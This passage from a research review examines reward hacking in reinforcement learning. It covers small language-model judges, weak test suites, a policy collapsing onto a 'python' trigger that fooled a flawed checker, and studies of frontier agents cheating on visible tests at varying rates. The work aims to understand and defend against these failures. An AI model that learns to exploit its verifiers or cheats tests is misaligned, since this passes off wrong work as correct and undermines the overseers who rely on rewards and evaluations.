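Using the perfect checker on every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

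### Two model judges for an 8-billion-parameter policy

Plesner and colleagues, who ran the random-flip experiments in the previous section, also trained Qwen3 8B with language models as judges. One judge had 4 billion parameters, and the other had 30 billion but activated only 3 billion at a time. Neither had special training for the job. Each judge read the program and the problem's existing tests and predicted whether each test would pass, so it had to predict how the program would run but not work out the right answers. The next table gives the policies' true scores on the validation problems. The untrained policy scored 0.487.

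| Reward | Peak score | Final score | Share of execution gain recovered, peak | Share recovered, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 | 100% | 100% |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 | 93% | 96% |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 | 53% | 42% |

The policy trained with the 4B judge peaked at step 39 and then got worse, while the judge's reward kept rising. This looks like over-optimization. (Gupta and Joshi list the run as a plateau, but it fits their own definition of divergence better, because the true score fell.)

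The judge that worked, the 30B one, has far more total parameters than the 4B judge but activates fewer for each token. Measured by active parameters, the policy was 2.7 times the size of the 30B judge and only twice the size of the 4B one. So a judge can use little compute per token and still give good rewards, although running the 30B judge requires storing all 30 billion parameters.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of what the real tests accepted, and the 4B judge accepted slightly more than the other. The 4B judge's weakness was precision, the share of accepted results that are real passes. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the TPR, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85, so if its TPR was 95%, its precision was between about 58% and 77%. If 70% of the results were real passes, then even at 77% precision the judge accepted about two thirds of the failures, which gives a rough estimate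 of 0.3 for J. With random flips of whole groups, the same policy reached 0.806 at a J of only 0.2, well above anything it reached with this judge. The comparison favours random errors because group flips are an unusually mild kind of noise. Still, we would expect such a gap if the policy was learning to produce programs that the judge wrongly accepted.

With one training run per judge, we can't tell how reliably either result would recur. Peak scores after clean training varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the gap of 0.167 between the judges is probably not all luck. But training with bad rewards can be much less predictable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on maths problems with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten runs collapsed. The decline with the 4B judge could be typical or just one of several possible outcomes.

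The experiment also can't show what made the 4B judge worse. The judges differ in design as well as size, and the researchers measured each one only on programs written by the policy it had trained. Precision falls when a policy writes fewer correct programs, so some of the 4B judge's low precision may come from its policy's failures. Testing both judges on the same programs would have separated this effect from the judges' own errors. The judge's rewards also came from training problems and the true scores from validation problems, so the growing gap between them doesn't identify a particular exploit.

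Training for verification probably helps a good deal. The 4-billion-parameter CodeScaler model recovered about as much as real tests did with a similar policy, without seeing any tests when it gave rewards. The two results aren't directly comparable because the problems and safeguards were different. The form of the verifier may matter too. In a study of maths verifiers that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy learned to exploit a verifier fine-tuned to write out its judgment, but not one that only classified answers.

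### Weak tests that did little harm

A weak test suite also makes systematic errors, since it accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how this affects training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set of machine-generated tests (about 105 per problem). Zhang did five 400-step runs with each set and kept everything else the same.

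The policies trained on the original tests collected 8.4 percentage points more reward than the others. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the larger test sets, they did only 0.20 points worse, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the drop. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable drop before running the experiment.

This is reassuring, but training didn't improve these policies much. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and less than 2 on HumanEval problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the improvement, so the share of execution gain recovered could be well below 100%.

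Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the main runs that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets, and 47.6% of them had real bugs. The rest failed because of problems such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The 95% interval for the share with real bugs is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs come from the same few problems.

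Rewarding real bugs did so little harm mainly because the policy didn't learn to write more of them. Programs that failed the larger test sets made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, later trained both for 800 steps, and again found no increase in this share. For one of them, though, the longer run would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

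Among programs that passed the weak tests, the untrained models produced 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of wrong output at least as often as the trained models did. Training seems to have left these mistakes in place without teaching new ones. The models did have an opportunity to learn to exploit the tests. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter tests, so all the positive reinforcement in those groups went to wrong programs.

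Another likely reason is that the gaps in a test suite are specific to particular problems. A program that doesn't handle negative numbers might pass the weak tests for one problem, but the same omission isn't rewarded on others, while correct programs usually pass the tests for every problem. No single habit is rewarded on every problem, the way writing "python" was in the arithmetic experiment. A small reward model is more likely to have a bias that the generator can exploit on every problem, such as a preference for long programs with many comments. Zhang's result is therefore better evidence about weak tests than about small trained verifiers.

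Weak tests are also easier to find in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many programs that passed the original tests failed the larger test sets. This predicted fairly well where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. The same check could reveal a learned verifier's most common errors, but it might miss a rare trigger that becomes common during training.

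### Why stronger generators might exploit more

Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. A stronger model can find exploits that such models would never produce by chance, and longer training gives it more opportunities. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a run of 400 steps could end before some exploits appear.

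Current agents sometimes cheat without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. The instruction may have encouraged cheating, and Vaid didn't train the models on the results. But if a policy started reinforcement learning with habits like these, and the verifier accepted the cheats, the policy would already have a common trigger that replaces real solutions. In the arithmetic experiments, such a trigger led to collapse when only 13% of answers contained it at the start.

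Some models' agents cheat far more often than others. On ordinary tasks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from the same tests as high as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

More capable policies don't always exploit a verifier sooner, as Gao and colleagues found when they compared two fairly weak policies. A policy with a low cheating rate can still earn undeserved rewards through unintentional errors, as Zhang's did.

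Even when a stronger generator isn't exploiting the verifier, its mistakes may also be harder to detect. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs that passed the weak tests and judge which were correct. Its AUC was 0.89 on programs by the small policy, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.62 on its own programs. Another frontier model did about equally badly on those same programs, so a bias toward its own work doesn't alone explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score. The two sets contained different programs, so the generator's strength may not explain the whole drop. But both judges were far larger than the verifiers people hope to use for low-compute rewards, and they did little better than chance on a frontier model's mistakes.
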